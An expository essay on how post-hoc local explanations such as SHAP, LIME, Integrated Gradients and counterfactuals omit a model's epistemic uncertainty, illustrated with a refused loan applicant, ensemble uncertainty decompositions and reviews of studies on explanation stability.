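# Epistemic Uncertainty in Post-Hoc Local Explanations

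## Local explanations and the two kinds of uncertainty

A post-hoc local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave its output for one particular input, such as a loan application or a patient. It is "post-hoc" because it is produced after training and leaves the model unchanged, and "local" because it covers only that input and may not hold for others. People want such explanations because the most accurate models are often deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which even experts struggle to read directly.

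Researchers in uncertainty quantification, a neighbouring field, measure how far a prediction deserves trust. They distinguish uncertainty due to randomness in the data from uncertainty due to too little data or the wrong model. Their field and research on explanations have mostly developed separately. Both bear on whether an explanation of a model's output can also show a reader how little evidence supported that output.

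### One refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and approves anyone at 0.65 or above. The model starts from a constant, adds 0.01 for each £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.02 for each £1,000 of debt, and adds 0.02 for each year in the current job. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has held the same job for ten years. The model outputs 0.50, so the lender refuses the application.

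A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000, has six years in the job and gets 0.60. Compared with that average, our applicant loses 0.10 for income, loses 0.08 for debt and gains 0.08 for the steady job. The three contributions add up to −0.10, the difference between our applicant's 0.50 and the average applicant's 0.60.

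A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the output would be different. If the applicant had earned £45,000, the output would have been 0.65 and the lender would have approved the application. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea with an almost identical example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. By their definition, the explanation ideally changes the input as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different. But this depends on how closeness is measured. Cutting the debt to £4,500 would also bring our applicant to 0.65, and the model doesn't determine whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than £7,500 less debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore think that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one. They also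 make clear that a counterfactual describes the model and not necessarily the world. A higher income would change the applicant's score even if it doesn't really make people repay.

### Where the scores come from

In the loan model, each feature acts alone, so the credit is easy to divide. In most models worth explaining, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a method needs a rule for dividing their joint effect. Three methods are common in the literature.

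LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the case being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first represent the input as parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. They switch off random subsets of the parts, run the model on each altered input, and record the outputs. They weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, then fit a linear model to the weighted results, limiting how many parts it can use. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. In their medical illustration, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. The procedure needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even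 close to the case, there may be no faithful linear fit.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine learning the applicant's features one at a time. Before the first, the best guess at the output is the average prediction, the base value. Each new feature moves the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the actual output. How far a feature moves it depends on what came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

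$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before feature $i$ in a random order. In any single order the moves add up to the prediction minus the base value, so their averages do too. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is how the loan scores above were calculated. In general, the formula requires $2^d$ evaluations of $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features; beyond that, software samples subsets of the features or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision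 trees.

Integrated Gradients is a method for models with a usable gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Suppose an output climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by choosing a neutral baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, and accumulating gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

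$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature receives its full credit of 1. The scores again add up to the output minus the baseline output. In practice, the sum takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

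SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even though each method's scores add up to the correct total. If the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), then Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about baselines. For a model that multiplies two features, evaluated at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from one half each to 0 and 1. In both examples, the differing scores are all valid because they describe different things about the same model. Since the model has not changed, this kind of disagreement doesn't show how much it has learned about the case.

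### Randomness and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might reasonably put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could resolve the uncertainty about the word with a dictionary, but no amount of study would improve their forecast for the coin.

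Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that of a coin toss, comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Predictive uncertainty is the total of the two for one prediction. A single probability does not show how much of each kind is present. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so few records that the estimate is little more than a guess.

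The phrase "more data or a better model" covers two problems. With few examples, a learning algorithm may pick the wrong model from a family, and more examples will correct that. But the family itself may be wrong, as when someone fits straight lines to a curve, and then no amount of data is enough.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on which features are available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature but separate when a second is added. If half of all applicants with a given loan form repay, the uncertainty is irreducible for a lender who sees only the form, but perhaps not for one who also sees bank statements. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the distinction as a modelling convention, not a property of the data. That seems right,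 and the convention does little harm as long as one remembers which features and family of models the label "aleatoric" depends on.

### Splitting the total

Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty requires more than one model. Suppose $M$ models fit the training data about equally well, and each gives a probability distribution for the label $y$ at the input $x$. Such a collection is called an ensemble, and its members can be separate models or random variants of one model. Uncertainty that every member shares counts as aleatoric, and disagreement among the members counts as epistemic. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived two versions of this split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

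When the label is a number, the natural measure is variance. Let member $m$ predict a mean $\mu_m$ with noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Then

$$\text{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The formula follows from the definition of variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. The mean square of $y$ under member $m$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ leaves the two terms. If one model predicts a hospital stay of 4 days and another predicts 8, each with a noise variance of 1, the total variance is 5, of which 1 is aleatoric and 4 is epistemic.

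Variance misses some disagreements between models. One model might predict a stay of either 2 or 10 days, while another predicts about 6 days with the same overall spread. Their means coincide, so the epistemic term is zero, even though the forecasts are very different. An entropy-based split is sensitive to the whole shape of each forecast, which is why *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses one. Entropy is also the usual choice for categorical labels.

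Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, measures in bits how unpredictable a label is: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. With $p_m$ for member $m$'s distribution and $\bar p$ for the average of them all,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\text{model})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between label and model. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the amount by which knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

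Now go back to the refused applicant and the output of 0.50. Two very different two-member ensembles could produce it.

| Members' probabilities of repayment | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the first ensemble, each member has an entropy of 1 bit, so learning which member is right would not reduce the uncertainty. In the second, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of $-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx0.08$ bits, so almost all the uncertainty is about which member is right. The variance split shows the same pattern. The total variance is 0.25 in both ensembles, but all of it is aleatoric in the first, while about 0.24 of it is epistemic in the second.

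### What a user should do differently

The kind of uncertainty may not matter if the lender must say yes or no immediately. Both ensembles put the probability of repayment at 0.50, so the expected loss is the same, and Bayesians often argue on these grounds that a single probability is enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that a decision-maker can often decline to decide, wait, or gather more information, and that the kind of uncertainty then matters a great deal.

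When both members predict 0.50, collecting more records of the same kind wastes money. The lender can price the loan as an even bet or ask for information the form leaves out. When one member predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the sensible course is to pass the file to a human underwriter and look for repayment records from similar applicants.

The kind of uncertainty may also affect the choice of explanation. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose withholding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, because explaining a model is of little use in a region where it had little data. When epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, they propose showing a counterfactual, since the classes mix there and a case with the other label is probably close by. They reserve feature attributions for cases where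 both uncertainties are low.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty helps when choosing what data to collect. In three small artificial problems, a model picked new points to label where either total or epistemic uncertainty was highest. After 150 rounds, the epistemic rule gave better predictions on two of the problems. On the harder of these, a simulated system with complicated noise, its average log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) was 1.18, against 0.57 for the total-uncertainty rule. On the third problem the two rules performed about equally, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. Toy problems like these are limited evidence, and critics cited in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) doubt that existing estimates separate the two kinds reliably.

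### Where the ensemble comes from

The example assumed ensemble members at 0.99 and 0.01, but in practice a method has to produce the members. Their agreement is evidence of low epistemic uncertainty only if the method could readily have produced members that disagree. The methods differ mainly in how much disagreement they allow and how much computation they need to produce it.

The textbook way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution, updates those distributions on the training data, and averages predictions over them. The exact calculation is feasible only for the simplest networks. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, training with the usual approximation, variational inference, takes about twice as much computation as training an ordinary network, and each prediction requires several runs of the network.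 Variational inference tends to settle around one good solution and ignore others that fit the data equally well, so it underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples of the weights directly, is more faithful but requires much more computation.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty with relatively little compute. During training, dropout switches off random units of a network. If dropout is left on at prediction time, each run uses a different variant of the network and gives a slightly different answer. The spread of these answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. The method requires no extra training, and the user chooses how many runs to make for each prediction. But the variants are similar to one another, and the estimate tends to be too low far from the training data, where it is most needed. The size of the spread also depends on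 the dropout rate, which also controls how strongly training is regularised.

Deep ensembles are the simplest of these methods and generally the best. One trains the same network several times, usually five, from different random starting points and compares the results. Different starting points lead to different solutions, so the members can disagree in ways that dropout variants cannot. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the resources, and so does explaining them. An Integrated Gradients explanation that needs 300 gradient calculations for one network needs 1,500 for five. Because of the computation required, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) left deep ensembles out of their comparison of methods for explaining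 uncertainty, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They used Monte Carlo dropout and a close relative that switches off connections instead of units.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Under the usual modeling choices, its uncertainty is small near the training points and grows with distance from them. For numerical labels with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the prediction and its uncertainty without sampling. The standard exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so large datasets need approximations. One approximation, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that unfamiliar inputs stay far from familiar ones. A prediction takes about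 as much computation as one run of the network, and the uncertainty estimates come close to those of a deep ensemble. However, because it is a single network, it cannot capture the disagreement between separate solutions that makes deep ensembles effective.

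## Why standard explanations leave model uncertainty out

A lender could use any of these methods to get a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty for the refused applicant, but the SHAP scores for the refusal would not change. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients work from one fitted model and one input, while epistemic uncertainty depends on which other models the training data would have allowed.

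### What goes into an explanation

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write an explanation as a function $e_\theta(x,f_\omega)$, where $x$ is the input, $f_\omega$ is the model with its fitted weights $\omega$, and $\theta$ is the explanation method's settings. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how wide a range of weights the data would have supported. Training yields a single value of $\omega$, and the function does not take the width of that range as an input.

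Chiaburu and colleagues added random noise to the last-layer weights of two small networks to see how uncertainty about a model carries over into its explanations. A trained network alone doesn't determine the right amount of noise, so they had to choose it themselves and tried standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5.

SHAP averages over a background sample of data, but this doesn't capture model uncertainty, because the sample contains inputs without their labels and the software runs the same fitted model on all of them. If one lender fits a model to 200 loans and another arrives at the same function from 200,000, both get identical scores for every applicant when they use the same background sample. This follows from the axiom that two models that compute the same function must receive the same attributions, which Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance. Exact Shapley values,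 Integrated Gradients and LIME all satisfy it. The axiom is sensible, because an explanation shouldn't change when a programmer rearranges a network without altering its outputs, but it also means that the amount of evidence behind the function cannot affect the scores.

The scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients must also add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the loan example, the three scores account for the whole −0.10, so moving part of the debt score to a separate uncertainty score would break the sum. A separate score would also make little sense, because uncertainty doesn't push a prediction up or down. LIME doesn't generally guarantee the sum, but its coefficients still come only from the outputs of one model. Similarly, a counterfactual search for the nearest approved applicant uses the model, the input and a measure of distance, but no information about rival models.

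Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy lists uncertainty in explanations as an open problem. They write that attributions are functions of a model and an input, but the model is itself a sample from a learning algorithm, so its explanation should plausibly inherit some uncertainty from training. Researchers have tried to capture this uncertainty with Bayesian networks and ensembles, but Sarpong and Commey think a principled framework is still missing. They ask whether an attribution should be a probability distribution and what the distribution for a single feature would then mean.

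### Two ensembles with the same explanation

Suppose both members of ensemble P compute $x_1+x_2$, while the two members of ensemble Q compute $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). For linear models with this baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its value.

| Model | Prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
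|---|---|---|---|
| P, either member | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q, first member | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Q, second member | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean of P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The variance of the predictions is 0 in P. In Q it is

$$\tfrac12\left[(4-2)^2+(0-2)^2\right]=4$$

The match between the last two rows is no accident of the chosen input. Averaging Q's members gives

$$\tfrac12\left[(x_1+3x_2)+(x_1-x_2)\right]=x_1+x_2$$

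which is P's function at every input. So no explanation computed from the mean prediction function alone can tell P and Q apart. This holds for attributions, for counterfactuals and for any method that someone may invent later. The nearest input with a mean output of 3, for instance, is (1.5, 1.5) in both cases. P's members both output 3 there, while Q's output 6 and 0.

Q could arise from training data in which $x_2$ was 0 in every record. Both members of Q reduce to $x_1$ on those records, so they fit equally well, as does $x_1+cx_2$ for any number $c$. The choice among these models first matters for the new case, where $x_2=1$. A learning algorithm biased toward small weights would set $c=0$, giving $x_2$ an attribution of 0, the same score as a feature that plentiful data had shown to be irrelevant.

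Explaining each member separately and averaging the results doesn't help, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear in the model. The average of the members' attributions equals the attribution of their average, which is (1, 1) again. Q differs in its attribution spread, the variation in a feature's attribution across models that fit about equally well. Both of Q's members give $x_1$ a score of 1, but they give $x_2$ scores of 3 and −1, so even the direction of its effect differs between them. A lender who publishes only the averages discards this spread. Some methods report it, or use the covariance of the members' attributions to explain the variance.

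### Error bars that measure something else

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP use randomly altered inputs, so two runs on the same applicant give slightly different scores. This variation, called explainer error, comes from the explanation method's sampling and doesn't measure uncertainty in the model, which stays fixed between runs. Drawing more samples shrinks the error even when epistemic uncertainty about the applicant is high.

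*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a simulation to show both explainer error and variation due to training. The outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature has no effect. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) is trained on 100 examples, and a plot of the tenth feature's average effect on its predictions can still suggest a pattern. Redrawing the plot ten times for the same forest with different evaluation samples shows the explainer error, and fitting ten new forests to ten new samples shows the variation due to training. These plots describe average effects, not single cases, but the paper also warns that on a small dataset, a feature with no true effect may get a nonzero Shapley value by chance, which could cancel out over several fits. It adds that the available confidence intervals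 for one common measure of feature importance assume a fixed model.

As Chiaburu and colleagues reduced the noise they were adding to the inputs, the variance of LIME's and sampled SHAP's explanations stopped falling at a certain level. They attributed the remaining variance to explainer error from the methods' own random sampling.

The TreeSHAP algorithm computes the scores exactly for decision trees, so there is no explainer error. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their reporting checklist with such a case, a credit-risk model with 14 features, and their entry for approximation is "exact computation; no sampling error". The entry is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the scores are certain, when a model refitted to a new sample of loans might give quite different ones.

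### Why practice rarely fills the gap

Most models produce no estimate of epistemic uncertainty that an explanation could use. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke et al., 2023) notes that neural networks for numerical prediction usually estimate only the mean, and that Bayesian neural networks remain less common than ordinary ones. As an alternative, it proposes adding a second output for the variance, which takes only one extra column of weights in the last layer, and running an ordinary explanation method on that output. The resulting explanation shows which features are associated with noisy outcomes. However, this variance is aleatoric, so even a model that outputs an uncertainty estimate may not estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

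Software reinforces the habit. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP need only a function that takes an input and returns a number, and users normally supply the prediction. Iversen and colleagues' approach shows that the same software can explain a variance instead, but the lender still needs a variance to supply.

The computation required may explain why a lender trains only one model, but it doesn't explain why a lender with an ensemble of five would show explanations only for their average prediction. Explaining five models takes five times as much computation as explaining one. But to explain the average prediction, the software must already run all five models on every altered input, so storing their outputs separately and calculating five sets of scores adds little.

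Classifiers add a further complication because their output is a probability, which already looks like a statement of uncertainty. An attribution for that probability mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For the refused applicant, it accounts for the same fall from 0.60 to 0.50 whether the ensemble's members agree on 0.50 or split between 0.99 and 0.01. The problem would be worse if the lender had trained only the member that outputs 0.99, because the attribution would then explain a confident approval with no sign that an equally good model would have refused the applicant.

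Researchers also have little incentive to change this, because the usual tests of an explanation measure its faithfulness to the fitted model. A standard one, infidelity, compares the change in output that the scores predict for an altered input with the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random amount subtracted from the input, $\phi$ is the list of attributions, and lower infidelity is better. For the mean function $x_1+x_2$ and the attributions (1, 1), both parts equal $I_1+I_2$, so the infidelity is zero. The explanation has the best possible score for both P and Q, even though the models in Q disagree about the direction of a feature's effect.

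*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) shows how lopsided testing has been. It reviews papers published from 2014 to 2020, 312 of which introduced an explanation method. It lists 31 papers that removed features one by one in order of importance and measured the effect on the model's output, but only two that checked the accuracy of confidence estimates included in explanations. Other methods may have included such estimates without anyone checking them. The review also reports a disagreement over whether explanations should include probabilities for their own correctness, given that people are poor at judging probabilities.

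The count stops at 2020, and researchers have since developed methods specifically for uncertainty. But in 2025 Chiaburu and colleagues still described the passage of uncertainty from model to explanation as largely unexplored, and in 2026 Schiller and colleagues wrote that studies of uncertainty attributions use such different tasks and metrics that they are hard to compare. Both groups had a reason to find a gap, because they were proposing a new method or benchmark. Their remarks are consistent with the earlier count, though, and Sarpong and Commey, whose survey proposes no uncertainty method, also treat the problem as open.

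### True to the model

A defender of ordinary attributions can accept all of this and still see nothing wrong with leaving model uncertainty out. The lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. Other models it might have trained played no part in the decision, so an explanation that mixed in their scores would misdescribe it. On this view, the model is fixed, the explanation should be true to it, and any uncertainty belongs in a separate display.

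*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) supports the first part. It compares two versions of SHAP that treat correlated features differently. The "interventional" version credits only features that the model uses, while the "observational" version can also credit features that merely correlate with them. In a mortality model that leaves out body mass index, the interventional version correctly gives it no credit, while the observational version gives it some.

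An explanation that assigns importance to a feature the model doesn't use is no help to a refused borrower. Chen and colleagues trained a model of default risk on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test was almost bound to favour truth to the model, since it measures only the model's output. But a refused borrower has to deal with that output, and Chen and colleagues conclude that truth to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

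Some existing methods also report uncertainty separately from the attribution. When Zhu and colleagues withhold an attribution, they show this statement instead: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to choose, for each case, an explanation method that needs more or less computation. In the example above, a variance printed next to the attribution would distinguish P from Q.

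Much of the objection is right. If someone asks why this lender refused this applicant, the scores should come from the model that made the decision. But an explanation can be faithful to the model and still report uncertainty, because a deployed ensemble is a fixed object too. The disagreement between Q's members at (1, 1) is as much a fact about the system as their average. Displaying the variance separately also doesn't give users everything they might need. A variance of 4 applies to the case as a whole, so an underwriter can't tell from it that the members agree on the score for $x_1$ and disagree only about $x_2$. The underwriter would want to know that before deciding which kind of records to look for.

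### About the model or about the world

The objection also depends on the assumption that people want to know about the model, but sometimes they use the model only to learn about something else. In Chen and colleagues' second case, biologists want to find the genes that determine how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues point out that many different models may represent the biology equally well. They took real gene measurements, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. In this simulation, the observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did.

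Being "true to the data" in this sense still does not account for model uncertainty. The observational version changes what SHAP assumes about the inputs, but it still explains one fitted model. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, and the interventional scores recovered more of the true genes. The data and the explanation method were the same, so changing only the model changed the answer about the genes.

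Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, call the two purposes model auditing and scientific inquiry. Explanations are already used for scientific inquiry in genomics, economics, environmental science and the study of vehicle collisions. They write that a practitioner usually picks one "best-fitting" model and treats its explanation as representative of the process that produced the data.

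Their argument against this is especially strong for local explanations. A flexible model could drastically change its prediction for one unusual input in a large dataset and leave all its other predictions alone. The average error would barely change, so the two versions would look equally good, but the explanations of that one prediction could be completely different. Marx and colleagues therefore construct an interval meant to contain the explanation of the best possible model, instead of explaining the one that training happened to produce. In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) reaches a compatible view from philosophy, that how much an explanation's robustness matters depends on how much one cares about real patterns in the world.

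Evidence suggests that readers often don't keep the two purposes apart. If they did, each purpose could have its own kind of explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors with no mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

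The third group was significantly more willing than either of the others to recommend that Tom act on the factors. Seeing the prediction alone made no significant difference to the recommendations. The third group did not consider the factors better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the counterfactuals apparently changed their view of causes. Every counterfactual referred explicitly to what "the AI system would have predicted", but people still applied it to the real world. In a second experiment, a notice that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

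The task may have encouraged this by asking for practical advice, but participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) also read too much into an explanation. They saw how much a model relied on each feature and wrongly inferred whether the feature had raised or lowered a particular prediction, which the explanation didn't show. Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey report that applied researchers have used attributions in published papers to claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

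None of these studies tested whether people would draw better conclusions if they could see the model's uncertainty, but they weaken the argument that it can be left out because an explanation concerns only the model. A notice saying that the explanation concerns only the model is easy to add and probably worth including. But someone who will act on Q's explanation anyway would find it more useful to know that the models agree about $x_1$ and that the data don't determine what $x_2$ does.

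## What happens to ordinary explanations where the model knows little

An explanation method does not receive epistemic uncertainty as an input, but a shortage of data could still affect its output indirectly. Where training examples are sparse, they barely constrain the function the model learns, and that function may fluctuate in ways the data do not support. Attributions computed there might be detectably erratic.

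Epistemic uncertainty may not show up in an ordinary explanation. Suppose a lender deploys only the first member of ensemble Q, which computes $x_1+3x_2$. At (1, 1) its attributions are 1 and 3, and at (1.1, 0.9) they are 1.1 and 2.7, so the features keep their order. The explanation is stable, even though an equally good model gives $x_2$ a score of −1. Whether ordinary explanations reflect epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how real learning algorithms behave where data are sparse.

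### Disagreement between models

In an early comparison, *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees and of small neural networks on three tabular datasets, then explained every member's predictions. They called a test case "out-of-distribution" if the members disagreed about it unusually strongly or had unusually low average confidence. These were ordinary cases from the same dataset, not data from a new population.

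On census records used to predict income, the attribution spread of exact Shapley values was more than five times as large for the uncertain cases as for the rest. With Integrated Gradients, it was more than twice as large. With SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of several noisy copies of the input, it was no larger.

For Shapley values, much of the increase is arithmetic. Each member's scores add up to its prediction minus its base value, so when the predictions lie far apart, the scores almost have to differ too. Individual explanations changed little. Their complexity, which is higher when credit is spread over more features, rose from 1.88 to 1.96. Faithfulness, measured as the correlation between a feature's score and the effect of hiding it, was about zero in both groups, so it hardly separates good explanations from bad ones. Apart from the spread, the differences between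 the groups are slight, though many are statistically significant. Shaikhina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attributions fail on uncertain cases.

### Disturbing the input

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne looked for signs of epistemic uncertainty in a single model's explanations. They perturbed an input, explained it again and measured how much the feature ranking changed. They used four tabular datasets: Wine Quality (wines that tasters had rated low or high), Dry Bean (seven varieties), Rice (two varieties) and Ecoli (protein locations in a bacterium), which has only 336 records.

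On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees. They estimated epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predictions across 20 refitted regressions, the forest's 100 trees or 50 dropout runs of the network. The boosted trees had no estimate of their own, so they took one from a separate forest. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of it.

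To compare two rankings of $d$ features, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of feature pairs that keep their order and $D$ is the number that swap. $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rice has seven features, which form 21 pairs, so three swaps give a $\tau$ of 0.71. The ranking uses the absolute size of each score, so a feature whose score switched from +0.08 to −0.08 would count as stable.

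The researchers took up to 100 test cases from each dataset and disturbed them at seven strengths by adding random noise, deleting values or shuffling features between cases. They also tested the neural network with adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to mislead a model. At each strength they averaged $\tau$ and the epistemic uncertainty over the cases, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across strengths. In nearly all settings the correlation was below −0.6, which they count as strong, so the rankings became less stable as uncertainty rose. The correlation was weaker on Ecoli and often weaker when they shuffled features. In a similar test on 100 photographs of tomato leaves, uncertainty rose and the similarity of the heat maps fell at every step, so the correlation was −1.0.

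These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares only a handful of averages, and the attacks had three or four strengths. With so few points, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation below −0.6 one time in six. A bigger problem is that the noise can affect both quantities, since it disturbs the explanation and also moves the input away from the training data. Anything that rises steadily with the noise, including the noise level itself, would pass this test.

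Mikriukov and colleagues avoid the problem in a further experiment on Wine, Bean and Rice. They sorted the undisturbed test cases into three equal groups by the forest's uncertainty, drew 50 from each, and applied the same strengths of noise to all of them. On every dataset and at every strength, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group. Differences in noise can't explain this. Explainer error can't either, because TreeSHAP is exact for forests. This is the best evidence that ordinary explanations behave differently where the model is uncertain.

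### What disagreement between trees measures

It is less clear that this uncertainty is epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) estimates it from a forest in which each tree predicts from the class frequencies in one of its leaves, the small group of training records that the tree places with the new case. If the true share of a class is $p$ and a leaf holds $n$ independent records, chance alone gives the observed share a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. With four records, that is 0.0625 when $p=0.5$ but only 0.012 when $p=0.95$. So trees tend to disagree more about a noisy case than about a clear one, even when they have the same amount of data on both.

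More data would normally shrink this variance, but deep trees can grow new leaves from the extra records instead of adding them to existing leaves. The forests in the stability tests could grow 15 levels deep, which allows 32,768 leaves, and Wine has only 4,547 training records. Some of the disagreement between trees might therefore persist no matter how many wines were added, and that part is by definition not epistemic. Consistent with this, Wine has more training records than Rice, yet its mean variance across trees is about three times as high (0.083 against 0.026). Mikriukov and colleagues attribute Wine's high floor of uncertainty to the tasters' subjective ratings.

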